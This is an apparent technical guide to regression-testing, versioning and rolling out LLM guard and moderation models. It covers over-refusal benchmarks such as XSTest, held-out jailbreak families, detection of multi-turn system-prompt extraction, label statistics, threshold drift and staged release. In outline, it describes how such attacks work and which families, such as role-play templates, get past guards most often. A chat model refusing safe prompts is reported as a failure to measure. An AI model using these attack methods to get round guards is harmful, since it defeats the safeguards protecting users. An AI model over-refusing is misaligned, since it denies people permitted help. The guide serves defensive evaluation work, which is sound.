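Functional tests for moderation models began with hate speech. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and listed 59 skills that a detector might need. They kept 29 and wrote a test for each. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless text that closely resembles it. Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates with a slot for the name of a group. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree too much about which jokes are hateful for a test to have a clear right answer.

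The table gives the accuracy of two commercial detectors of the time on five of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | Google Jigsaw's Perspective | Two Hat's SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate phrased as a negated positive statement | Hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
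| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 84.1% | 100% |

Perspective caught nearly all the hateful messages but also flagged most of the messages objecting to hate. SiftNinja scored very well on the harmless tests only because it flagged almost nothing. A suite needs both hateful and harmless tests to tell these failures apart.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to find chat models that refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types, such as words with two meanings and violence in video games, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing "Kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Guard developers now use it to measure false alarms, and current guards have nearly solved it. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe prompts (12 of 250), and the one in *Efficient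 Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flags 4.0% (10 of 250). XSTest can still detect serious damage from an update, but it can no longer rank good guards.

A small functional test can be useful in a regression suite because, as Xie and colleagues found, an update can break most of a group of similar cases at once. With 25 cases per skill, a loss on that scale is obvious, but a drop from 92% to 88% is a single case, which is too little to indicate a regression.

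Researchers have extended both suites. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) expands XSTest to 12 types, with 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, and marks the words in each prompt most likely to trigger a refusal. A team that finds new false alarms could use those marks to check whether they share a trigger. The successors to HateCheck mostly add languages.

### Languages, long inputs and conversations

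*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with up to 27 tests in each. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They translated 655 templates into each language with help from language models and native speakers, then had three native speakers review each of the 16,415 generated cases. Only 13,579, or 83%, passed, which suggests that an automatically translated suite can't be trusted without review. A language model wrote another 19,802 more colloquial cases, of which reviewers checked 400. The detectors that Ng and colleagues tested struggled most with slang, and also had trouble with implicit hate and replies that oppose hate.

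Long inputs are easy to generate from prompts already in the suite. A team can place a harmful prompt at the start, middle or end of a long harmless document and check that the verdict stays the same. It should do the same with acceptable prompts, because the added text alone can flip verdicts, as She et al. found when they attached Wikipedia passages to queries. The test would also expose software that silently cuts off long inputs before they reach the guard.

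Conversations are harder because each message can be harmless by itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. An attacker might first ask about its "guidelines" and later ask for the precise wording, and both questions could come from an ordinary user. The paper's detector links each query to the most similar earlier one and classifies the resulting pattern of links. A suite for this kind of attack needs whole sessions, including harmless ones in which a user keeps rephrasing a request, and a guard that sees one message at a time cannot pass it, regardless of its training.

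Context can also make a request acceptable. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a sociology class debating controversial questions, with 20 prompts for each. Every prompt is safe in its scenario, though many would be unsafe elsewhere. The chat model DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 96% of their single safe prompts but averaged only somewhat above 60% across the scenarios. A guard that ignores earlier messages would probably make similar mistakes.

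### Acceptable traffic in its natural mix

Functional tests deliberately overrepresent tricky cases, so their false positive rate is a poor estimate of the rate users will experience. To estimate that rate, the team needs a random sample of real, acceptable traffic.

Testing on curated prompts instead of real traffic can be badly misleading. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions to set each detector's threshold so that it should flag 5% of acceptable prompts. They then applied the same thresholds to prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. One detector, run on four language models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but revealed that the detector missed most attacks in some families, even where its AUC was high.

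Their set-up also shows how few cases can determine a threshold. If a team aims to block 1% of acceptable traffic and has 200 examples of it, the two highest-scoring examples largely determine the threshold. A different sample of 200 could give a different threshold.

### Attack families kept out of training

The held-out part of the suite contains whole families of attacks that the team never uses to train the guard, set its threshold or choose between candidate versions. Only this part measures performance on unfamiliar attacks. Fomin's held-out datasets showed that a random sample of familiar prompts is a poor substitute.

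The held-out attack families should differ from one another and from the training data. Nayan and colleagues trained their detector on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth, with an average recall of 99.98%. But all four families pursue the same goal, so the fourth may have been fairly similar to the three used for training. A taxonomy can help a team choose families that work in different ways. For example, the one behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-message jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms, and a team could hold out several that have little in common.

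Many small families are better than a few large ones. Suppose a guard catches about 70% of attacks on average, but its recall varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points. If F is the number of families and m the number of prompts in each, the standard error of average recall is roughly

√(0.20² / F + 0.70 × 0.30 / (F × m))

This is 9.2 points with 500 prompts in five families, and 4.9 points with 500 prompts in 20 families. Adding prompts to the original five families could never bring it below 8.9 points.

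### When a case has to leave the held-out part

Once the guard has trained on a prompt, a correct verdict on it may reflect memorization, so the prompt no longer provides evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The team has to remove it from the cases used for that purpose, along with the rest of its family, because the guard has now trained on the disguise they share. These prompts can move to the file of fixed failures, which the team uses to check that the guard still classifies them correctly.

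Copies of held-out prompts can remain in the training data by accident. Fomin compared texts and internal activations across his 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All the duplicates were harmless, such as common instructions and email headers. A team should therefore compare the whole held-out set with each new batch of training data, and look for close paraphrases as well as exact matches.

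Removing families shrinks the held-out part, so it needs a supply of new ones. Live traffic is one source. Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation x lies from the training data by converting texts to embeddings φ and averaging over the ten nearest training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The method keeps a conversation if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples would when each is measured against the rest. It then groups these conversations and sends a group to the security staff once it reaches 30 conversations. Ming and colleagues use this method to find new kinds of harm to train on, but a team could set some of the confirmed groups aside for testing instead.

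Another approach is to generate new attacks, as Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful requests, ran eight published attack methods against four small open models, and kept the prompts that broke the most models as a benchmark. These single-message prompts broke ten other models 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for the original requests. A team can renew the benchmark by rerunning the program with a new attack method or different random choices.

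Choosing the hardest prompts has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often two models' scores differed clearly, with 95% intervals that did not overlap.

| How they chose the prompts | Attacks that succeeded | Pairs of models with clearly different scores |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| The best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| The best prompts overall | 81.8% | 71.1% |

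A regression suite needs to distinguish between two versions of a guard, and the hardest set was the worst at distinguishing between models. The choice of models to attack also matters, because prompts selected for beating the current guard will make the next version look better than it is. Attacking other companies' guards would avoid this bias if the attacks transfer between guards as they did between chat models.

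### Keeping scores comparable after a refresh

New test cases make it hard to compare a new score with an old one. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, harmful requests, attacks and automated judge had all changed.

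In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with people's shopping habits. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a live set drawn from recent threats. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, turns weaknesses it finds into new tasks but keeps the success criteria fixed within each evaluation.

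The simplest way to compare guard results across old and new test sets is to run the old guard on both. Suppose version 4.2 caught 82% of the attacks in last quarter's set, and version 4.3 catches 74% of those in the new one. If version 4.2 catches only 70% of the new set, the new attacks are harder and version 4.3 is probably better, despite its lower score. This comparison requires the team to keep the old version in working order. Replacing a quarter of the families at a time would also keep most of the test the same from one release to the next.

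### How many labels?

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that tests each new version of a model automatically and calculates how many labelled cases the test needs. Its basic formula is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than ε. For a margin of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, which gives 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 cases. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. The formula covers errors in only one direction. Covering both means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the total to about 49,500.

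To measure a guard's recall this precisely, a team would need 46,000 harmful cases, plus as many acceptable ones for the false positive rate. Renggli and colleagues assume an engineer can label a case in two seconds. A disguised jailbreak could easily take a minute, and at that speed 46,000 cases would take one person about 19 weeks.

Most teams will settle for less. The formula is also cautious, since it allows for any true rate. If recall is near 90%, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

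n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / ε²

A margin of three points then takes about 380 harmful cases, and a margin of one point takes about 3,460. These numbers apply to each group the team wants to report separately, so a three-point margin on each of 12 attack families would take about 4,600 harmful cases.

### Why reusing a test set costs so much

The more often a team reuses the same labelled cases to test new versions, the more likely it is that some version passes by luck. The table shows how many cases ease.ml/ci requires to allow for this. All four rows are for a one-point margin and 99.99% reliability.

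| Use of the test set | Labels |
|---|---|
| One version | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, with results hidden from the developers | 63,381 |
| 32 versions, with each pass or fail revealed | 156,956 |
| 32 versions, with a new test set for each | About 2 million in total |

Hiding the results from the developers adds fairly little to the required suite size. They would have built the same 32 models whatever the test found, so each model gets 1/32 of the permitted error probability. Replacing δ with δ/32 adds ln(32), or about 3.5, to the numerator.

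If developers see each result, they might build one model after a pass and a different one after a fail. After 32 results there are 2³², or about four billion, possible histories, each of which could lead to a different model. The bound has to cover them all, so δ becomes δ/2³². This adds only ln(2³²), or about 22, to the logarithm in the bound, but that still more than triples the original number of examples.

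Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which the developers see every result, but the team replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then the developers can only have seen failures, so the test needs only 63,381 labels. This works well when passing is rare. Four of Sangfor's six published rounds passed without any correction, and at that rate a guard team would replace its test set after almost every release.

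Even the largest of these numbers is enough only if the developers learn no more than one bit per version. If they read the failed prompts, they learn far more, and if they train on them, the guarantee no longer applies. In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) therefore separate the people who build models from those who label test data. Their system encrypts the test set so that only the labellers can read it, and gives the developers a different set to study. When a test set has been used as many times as the guarantee allows, ease.ml/ci releases it to the developers, which is also a good way to enlarge a guard's file of known cases.

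### Labelling only the disagreements

When two versions of a guard give the same verdict on a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so that prompt doesn't affect which version is more accurate. A team can therefore compare their accuracy by running both on a large unlabelled sample and labelling only the prompts where they disagree.

Renggli and colleagues combine this with a tighter bound that applies when few verdicts change. If at most a share p of them differ, the number of unlabelled cases needed for one comparison is

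n = ln(4/δ) / (p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

With p at 10% and the same precision as before, n is about 21,900, but people have to label only a tenth of these cases, or 2,188. If only 3% of verdicts change, n falls to about 7,000 and the number of labels to 211. The saving in labels shrinks when the team reuses the sample. For 32 versions with every result revealed, ease.ml/ci needs a pool of about 67,000 cases, and each version could require up to 6,700 labels at 10% disagreement.

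This method measures the difference between two versions but not the recall of either, because the team still wouldn't know how many harmful prompts both missed.

It does let the team spend more effort on each label, which matters for jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels and found that it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't hold across their whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and it flagged only 18.7% under attack. The human-labelled responses were presumably harder than average. Cases on which two versions of a guard disagree are probably harder than average too, so a team should be wary of leaving them to an automated judge.

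### A paired test

Suppose a team runs two versions on 1,000 harmful prompts. The new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 15 that the old one missed, so recall has fallen from, say, 90.0% to 88.5%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, asks whether an imbalance this large could easily be chance. It ignores the 955 prompts on which the versions agree. If the update made no real difference to recall, each of the other 45 would be equally likely to flip either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

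(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

which corresponds to a probability of 0.025. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few flips, gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 in 45 coin tosses. It is 0.036, so the fall is probably real. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points.

If the team compared the two recall figures as if they came from separate samples, it would get a probability of 0.28 and would likely dismiss the drop. Pairing removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others.

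The test assumes that flips are independent, but flips among variants of one prompt are not. If the 45 flips came from nine templates with five variants each, the evidence would be six templates lost and three gained. A split at least that uneven has a probability of 0.51 by chance, so it is no evidence of a change. A team should therefore run the test on templates or families when the cases within them tend to flip together.

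Running the test on many families also produces false alarms. With 20 families and a cut-off of 0.05, the chance that at least one will look worse when nothing has changed is 64%. Writing fresh prompts for the flagged family and testing both versions again would usually show whether the drop is real.

The team should read every newly missed prompt, even when the test finds no clear change in recall. Suppose the updated model misses eight harmful prompts that the old one caught, and catches four that the old one missed. The p-value is 0.39, well short of significance, but the eight prompts now get through, and an attacker who kept them can use them.

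### When nothing fails

A perfect score leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If a guard fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a guard wrongly blocks none of 3,000 acceptable requests, the team can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. With one wrong block, the limit rises to about 0.16%. A perfect score on XSTest's 250 safe prompts would give a limit of 1.2%, though only for prompts like those in XSTest.

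A 0.1% error rate may be too high for a large product. A service that handles a million acceptable requests a day could pass the 3,000-case test and still block 1,000 of them. The rule also requires a random sample, and a file of 3,000 fixed failures isn't one. A perfect score on that file shows that those bugs have stayed fixed, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the error rate for live traffic.

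### An attacker does not sample

All these calculations describe an average over the distribution that supplied the test cases. If a share w of the harmful prompts comes from each attack family, and the guard catches a share r of that family, the suite measures

average recall = Σ w · r

An attacker can ignore the weights and use the family with the lowest r. In the MLCommons results, an average of 18.7% of responses under attack were unsafe, but the figure was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and between 12% and 15% for several other categories. Adding test cases would not bring the average closer to the rate for an attacker who prefers role-play. Reporting each family separately helps, but only with families the team already knows about.

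Fresh red-teaming, in which people or programs search for new ways past the current guard, can find some failures that the stored cases miss. Nayan and colleagues tested their detector against two attack programs that revise their questions after each response. The programs almost never recovered the hidden instructions word for word, but their partial recovery scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the model and the attack. Recall on stored attacks, even at 99.98%, does not measure this partial recovery.

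Red-teaming, however, is a poor way to compare versions. Zhang and colleagues point out that it produces different prompts for each model, often with unequal effort, and that small changes in the set-up can greatly change how often attacks succeed. A team can reduce the problem by giving the same attackers the same number of attempts against both versions. It still can't apply the rule of three to a failed search, because one attacker's attempts are related to each other. Even if 3,000 of them find nothing, someone with a different idea may succeed on the first try.

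A new attack technique that the red team discovers would make an excellent held-out family, but only if the team doesn't train the guard model on it. Holding it out leaves customers exposed, so if the hole is serious, the team has to train on the technique to close it. The technique can then no longer test how the model handles attacks it wasn't trained on. The held-out part of the suite will therefore last only if people keep finding new attacks at least as fast as updates add them to the training data.

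## How should guard model versions be released and rolled back?

A guard model that has passed its regression suite still has to replace a version that is screening live traffic. The team may release something slightly different from what it tested, and if the release goes badly, the team may no longer be able to run the old version.

### What a version has to identify

A version number should fix everything that can affect the verdict on a given input: the weights, numerical precision, tokenizer, template, policy text, threshold and surrounding rules. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces the network processes, so a new tokenizer changes the network's input even when the prompt is the same. The surrounding rules determine how much of a text the guard receives and what happens after a block.

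These rules are easy to overlook. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Changing such a limit would alter verdicts on long texts without any change to the model. The action taken after a block also matters. A false positive from Anthropic's biology classifier disrupts the user less than a refusal would, because a less capable model still answers.

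A team can compute a hash of all these parts, a short fingerprint that changes if any part changes, and log it with every verdict. When a user complains about a block, the team can find the exact version responsible and rerun it.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3. This refers to compatibility, but the weights and tokenizer are both different, so developers who make the swap should expect some verdicts to change.

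### Resetting the threshold

Retraining usually shifts the scores of acceptable requests as well as harmful ones, so keeping the old threshold can change the false positive rate. For example, a hypothetical guard might use the gap between two logits as its score, as Shieldstral does. The gap averages −7 on acceptable requests and 4 on harmful ones, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Retraining raises the averages to −6 and 5.5.

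| Version and threshold | Acceptable requests blocked, of 10,000 | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.5 | 98 | 909 |
| New, 0.5 | 228 | 967 |
| New, 0.73 | 98 | 933 |

At the old threshold, recall seems to rise by 5.8 points, but more than half of that gain comes from the model blocking more inputs of all kinds. With the threshold reset to restore the old false positive rate, the gain is 2.4 points.

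To find that threshold, the team scores a random sample of live requests with the new version and sorts them from highest to lowest score. People then label requests from the top until they have found the permitted number of acceptable ones. For a 1% false positive rate on a sample of 10,000, they stop at about the hundredth acceptable request and set the threshold at its score. They may need to label only a few hundred requests, because the ones further down don't affect the threshold.

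Skipping the labels and blocking the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic would set the threshold too high. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, harmful requests make up most of that top 1%. In the example, the threshold would be about 0.94 and recall would drop to 82%.

The sample also has to be large enough for the target false positive rate. For a target of 1%, a sample of 10,000 acceptable requests has 100 above the threshold, and the true rate probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. For a target of 0.1%, the same sample has only ten above the threshold, and the range is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. A second sample that wasn't used to choose the threshold gives a fairer check.

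Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly sets the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. In one two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The researchers used the 0.1% rule only for the second stage. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second. A team that retrains one stage of such a system has to reset its threshold using the rule for that stage.

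### Fixed snapshots and moving names

A team that hosts its own guard model decides when to update it, while a customer using a provider's guard through an API depends on the versions the provider offers. The provider may let customers request a snapshot, which is a fixed version, or it may offer only a name that always points to the latest version.

OpenAI has offered both kinds of name for its free moderation service. For an earlier, text-only generation, it upgraded *text-moderation-latest* automatically and promised advance notice before changing *text-moderation-stable*. According to *ModerationCreateParams*, a page documenting OpenAI's Python library, *text-moderation-latest* was the default, and the stable model might be slightly less accurate. In *Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had never specified a model quotes a notice that the latest model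 would change the next day. Because that model was the default, the developer's application would switch guards with a day's notice and no change to its code.

OpenAI's *text-moderation-stable* page shows that the stable name pointed to a snapshot called *text-moderation-007*, and the "latest" name eventually pointed to the same snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced the end of all three names on April 28, 2025, and shut them down on October 27, so choosing a fixed version only postponed the change.

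Developers can call *omni-moderation-latest* or a dated snapshot, *omni-moderation-2024-09-26*. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time", so customers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them after each upgrade.

The snapshot avoids that work, but the published evidence for it is old. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training on de-identified real-world data, expert labels and generated examples, with active learning to select the examples most worth labelling. The published evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024, and OpenAI notes that they don't cover more recent datasets. A customer who stays on the snapshot therefore has a stable guard but little published evidence of how it handles newer attacks.

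In Amazon's Bedrock service, customers edit a working draft of their guardrail (Amazon's name for a set of filters and policies), then freeze it as a numbered version that their application calls. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* explains that they can compare versions in a test window and switch between them. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail Version*, a third-party reference, describes each version as an immutable snapshot. Freezing the settings doesn't necessarily freeze the classifiers that Amazon runs, so a customer who needs identical verdicts should ask whether both stay fixed.

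### How silent updates to Perspective changed published results

Perspective API returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and researchers used it widely to grade language models. Jigsaw retrained it without giving users versions they could pin, and acknowledged that it couldn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effects of retraining by rescoring old texts with the API.

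They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 99,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored for toxicity by September 2020. At that time, 21,744 scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic". In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

The drift also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models and kept adding new ones, even though it had been running for only about six months. Perspective had scored each model's responses when the model joined, so the ranking compared scores from different versions of the classifier. Rescoring all the responses changed the measured share of toxic text for 13 models and the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd.

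Researchers could also mix versions within one experiment. Many kept the dataset's published prompt scores and scored only the new responses, which made models look less toxic than when one version scored both. The main toxicity measure for one recent detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the drop.

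The updates may have been improvements, since slurs and coded language change. But the same text got a different result under the same name and threshold, with no label to show why.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever a model is added, and rescore everything if the control results change. A customer of a hosted guard can use the same method by sending a few hundred fixed texts every day, including some that score close to the threshold. Small random differences between runs are normal, but a consistent shift would reveal a new version. This check would give almost no information about how the new version handles unfamiliar attacks.

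Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can rescore an old experiment with it. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a successor with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones.

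### Reading a developer's own comparison

When a guard model's weights are open, anyone can keep the old version and run both versions on the same prompts. Developers also publish their own comparisons, such as the one in the table, which shows Llama Guard 4's changes relative to Llama Guard 3. The figures come from Hugging Face's release post and the model card that NVIDIA hosts, and they appear to be in percentage points.

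| Test of responses | Recall | Change | False positive rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | +4 | 11% | −3 |
| Seven other languages | 43% | −2 | 3% | −1 |
| One image | 41% | +10 | 9% | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | +20 | 9% | −1 |

Recall fell in the other languages, but so did the false positive rate, so the new version may simply block slightly less often. If so, a lower threshold would recover the lost recall. The English result is more convincing because both measures improved. The 20-point gain on inputs with several images is partly due to a limitation of the old model, which accepts only one image and so processed only the last.

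These numbers aren't comparable with the ones Meta published for Llama Guard 3. Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4% on English responses. The newer comparison implies 65% and 14% for the same model, because the test set was different. A team that compared the recall figures on the two models' cards would conclude that recall had fallen by 24 points, when it had risen by four on the same test set.

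Averages can also hide regressions in particular languages. Meta reported much lower false positive rates for Llama Guard 3 than for Llama Guard 2. The rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0% in English, but rose from 1.2% to 3.6% in French, from 3.2% to 6.0% in Portuguese and from 0.1% to 2.3% in Spanish. One threshold can't restore the old rate in every language, so a team with many Spanish-speaking users might need a separate threshold for Spanish.

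### When configuration gets less testing than code

Releasing a new threshold or a reworded policy with fewer checks than new weights is risky, even though the change can seem smaller. The security company CrowdStrike released its configuration updates with fewer checks until July 19, 2024, when one crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million.

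CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new sensor code to its own machines first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data, went into production after a check by an automatic validator, without a staged release.

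CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first live rules also had wildcards there. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), there were four live releases between March 5 and April 24, and all performed as expected.

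On July 19, a new rule required a specific value in the last field. The validator was also written as if 21 values would be available, so it approved the rule. The sensor then tried to read past the end of its list and crashed the operating system.

CrowdStrike had released the rule partly because earlier ones had worked, but none of those had used the faulty field. Changes to a guard's policy text could fail in the same way. A hundred successful edits to short policies are weak evidence that the first very long policy will work, because its length might push part of the document beyond the guard's input limit.

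After the failure, CrowdStrike added checks on the number of fields, tests that put a specific value in every field, and testing of every new rule. It also began releasing new rules in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. A guard team can send threshold changes and policy edits through the same release stages as new weights, even if they need different amounts of retesting (covered in the next section).

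The comparison with guards has a limit. Releasing the rule to a small group first would have exposed the crash within minutes, but a guard that has stopped recognising one kind of attack keeps running normally.

### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version scores live traffic while the old version still makes the decisions, so the test doesn't affect users. The team can see whether the new version crashes, responds slowly or would block far more than expected, and can collect the requests on which the two versions disagree.

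Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode, where it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's earlier system. A lower flag rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and a shadow run without labels can't distinguish between the two. Anthropic also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and none of them found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

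During shadow running, the new version's blocks don't take effect, so the team doesn't learn which ones would annoy users or how attackers would adapt. The team also can't test a new output guard on prompts that the live guard blocks, because the protected model never writes a response to them.

A staged release enforces the new version's decisions on a growing share of traffic, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then all of it, so affected users can complain. The team should divide traffic by account rather than by request. If each request had an independent 5% chance of going to the new version, an attacker who sent the same prompt 20 times would have a 64% chance of reaching it at least once, and could exploit whichever version was weaker.

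A short trial is much better at finding false positives than rare harms. A service that receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would test it on 10,000 requests a day. In the earlier threshold example, wrong blocks would rise from about 98 to 228 per 10,000 acceptable requests, which the team would notice within a day. A type of attack that occurs once in a million requests would reach the trial group about once every 100 days. A three-day trial would have only a 3% chance of including one, and the team would still have to recognise it. The trial would have to last about 300 days to have a 95% chance of including one.

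One argument for releasing a guard that blocks too much and relaxing it later is that users may complain about wrong blocks, while successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5's biology classifier. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's launch by weeks or months. Before relaxing the rules, it asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes.

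Deliberate testing can cover attacks that are unlikely to occur in a live trial. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that a US and a UK government body tested several iterations of the company's jailbreak classifiers before deployment. Live use then provides data for the next version. An Anthropic policy archived by ConductAtlas commits the company to regularly updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response and its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report weaknesses.

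### Running the old and new versions together

A team can also keep the old version running and block a request if either version would. The two versions together still block everything the old one would have caught, but they also block every harmless request that either one wrongly flags.

The earlier example, in which an update broke 300 cases and fixed 400, shows how much. That example had 1,000 harmful cases and 9,000 acceptable ones.

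| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Acceptable cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 850 (85%) | 650 (7.2%) |
| New version alone | 800 (80%) | 500 (5.6%) |
| Block if either blocks | 920 (92%) | 830 (9.2%) |
| Block only if both block | 730 (73%) | 320 (3.6%) |

Under the either-blocks rule, the guard catches the 850 harmful cases that the old version caught, plus 70 that only the new version caught. It also wrongly blocks the same 650 cases as the old version, plus 180 more. Raising both thresholds would reduce the false positives, but the guard would then miss some of the harmful cases that the old version caught.

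If the team runs the old and new versions together and blocks any prompt that either one flags, some of the old test results on unfamiliar attacks still apply. For example, if the old version blocked 82% of a held-out attack family, the pair will block at least those same prompts however the new version behaves, provided that the old version's settings and inputs stay the same. The pair will also block any untested attacks that the old version would have blocked. But its false positive rate will be at least as high as the old version's and may be higher, so the team has to measure it again.

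Under the either-blocks rule, an update can't reduce false positives, because the old version's wrong blocks still apply. If Anthropic had kept its original biology classifier running beside the August version, every request that the original blocked would still have gone to the weaker model. Running costs also rise with each old version kept. With five in place, a request would have to pass six guards.

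A narrower approach may be more practical, such as letting the old guard block only in the most dangerous categories, or running both versions for a few weeks while people review the cases where the two disagree. In the example, the versions disagree on 700 of 10,000 cases. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have 70,000 disagreements daily, so people could review only a sample.

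### Rolling back

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. Computers that came online after that were safe, but those that had already crashed needed repair, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of the usual number of sensors to be online again. Rolling back a guard model likewise stops further damage but can't recall harmful answers users already received.

The team can roll back quickly only if it has kept every part of the old guard version and a server ready to run it. Restoring the old weights but keeping the new threshold would create a combination that nobody has tested. Changing the protected model in the same release causes a similar problem, because the old guard was tested with the previous protected model. Releasing the guard and the protected model separately avoids this.

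It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. If the old guard wrongly blocks about 98 of every 10,000 acceptable requests, the count will usually vary between 78 and 118 by chance. An alarm set at 130 would rarely go off falsely and would easily catch a rise to 228. Live block counts also include harmful requests, so the team would need to label a sample of the blocks or set the alarm on total blocks. No comparable alarm exists for missed attacks, which the team may learn about only from a red team or an outside report.

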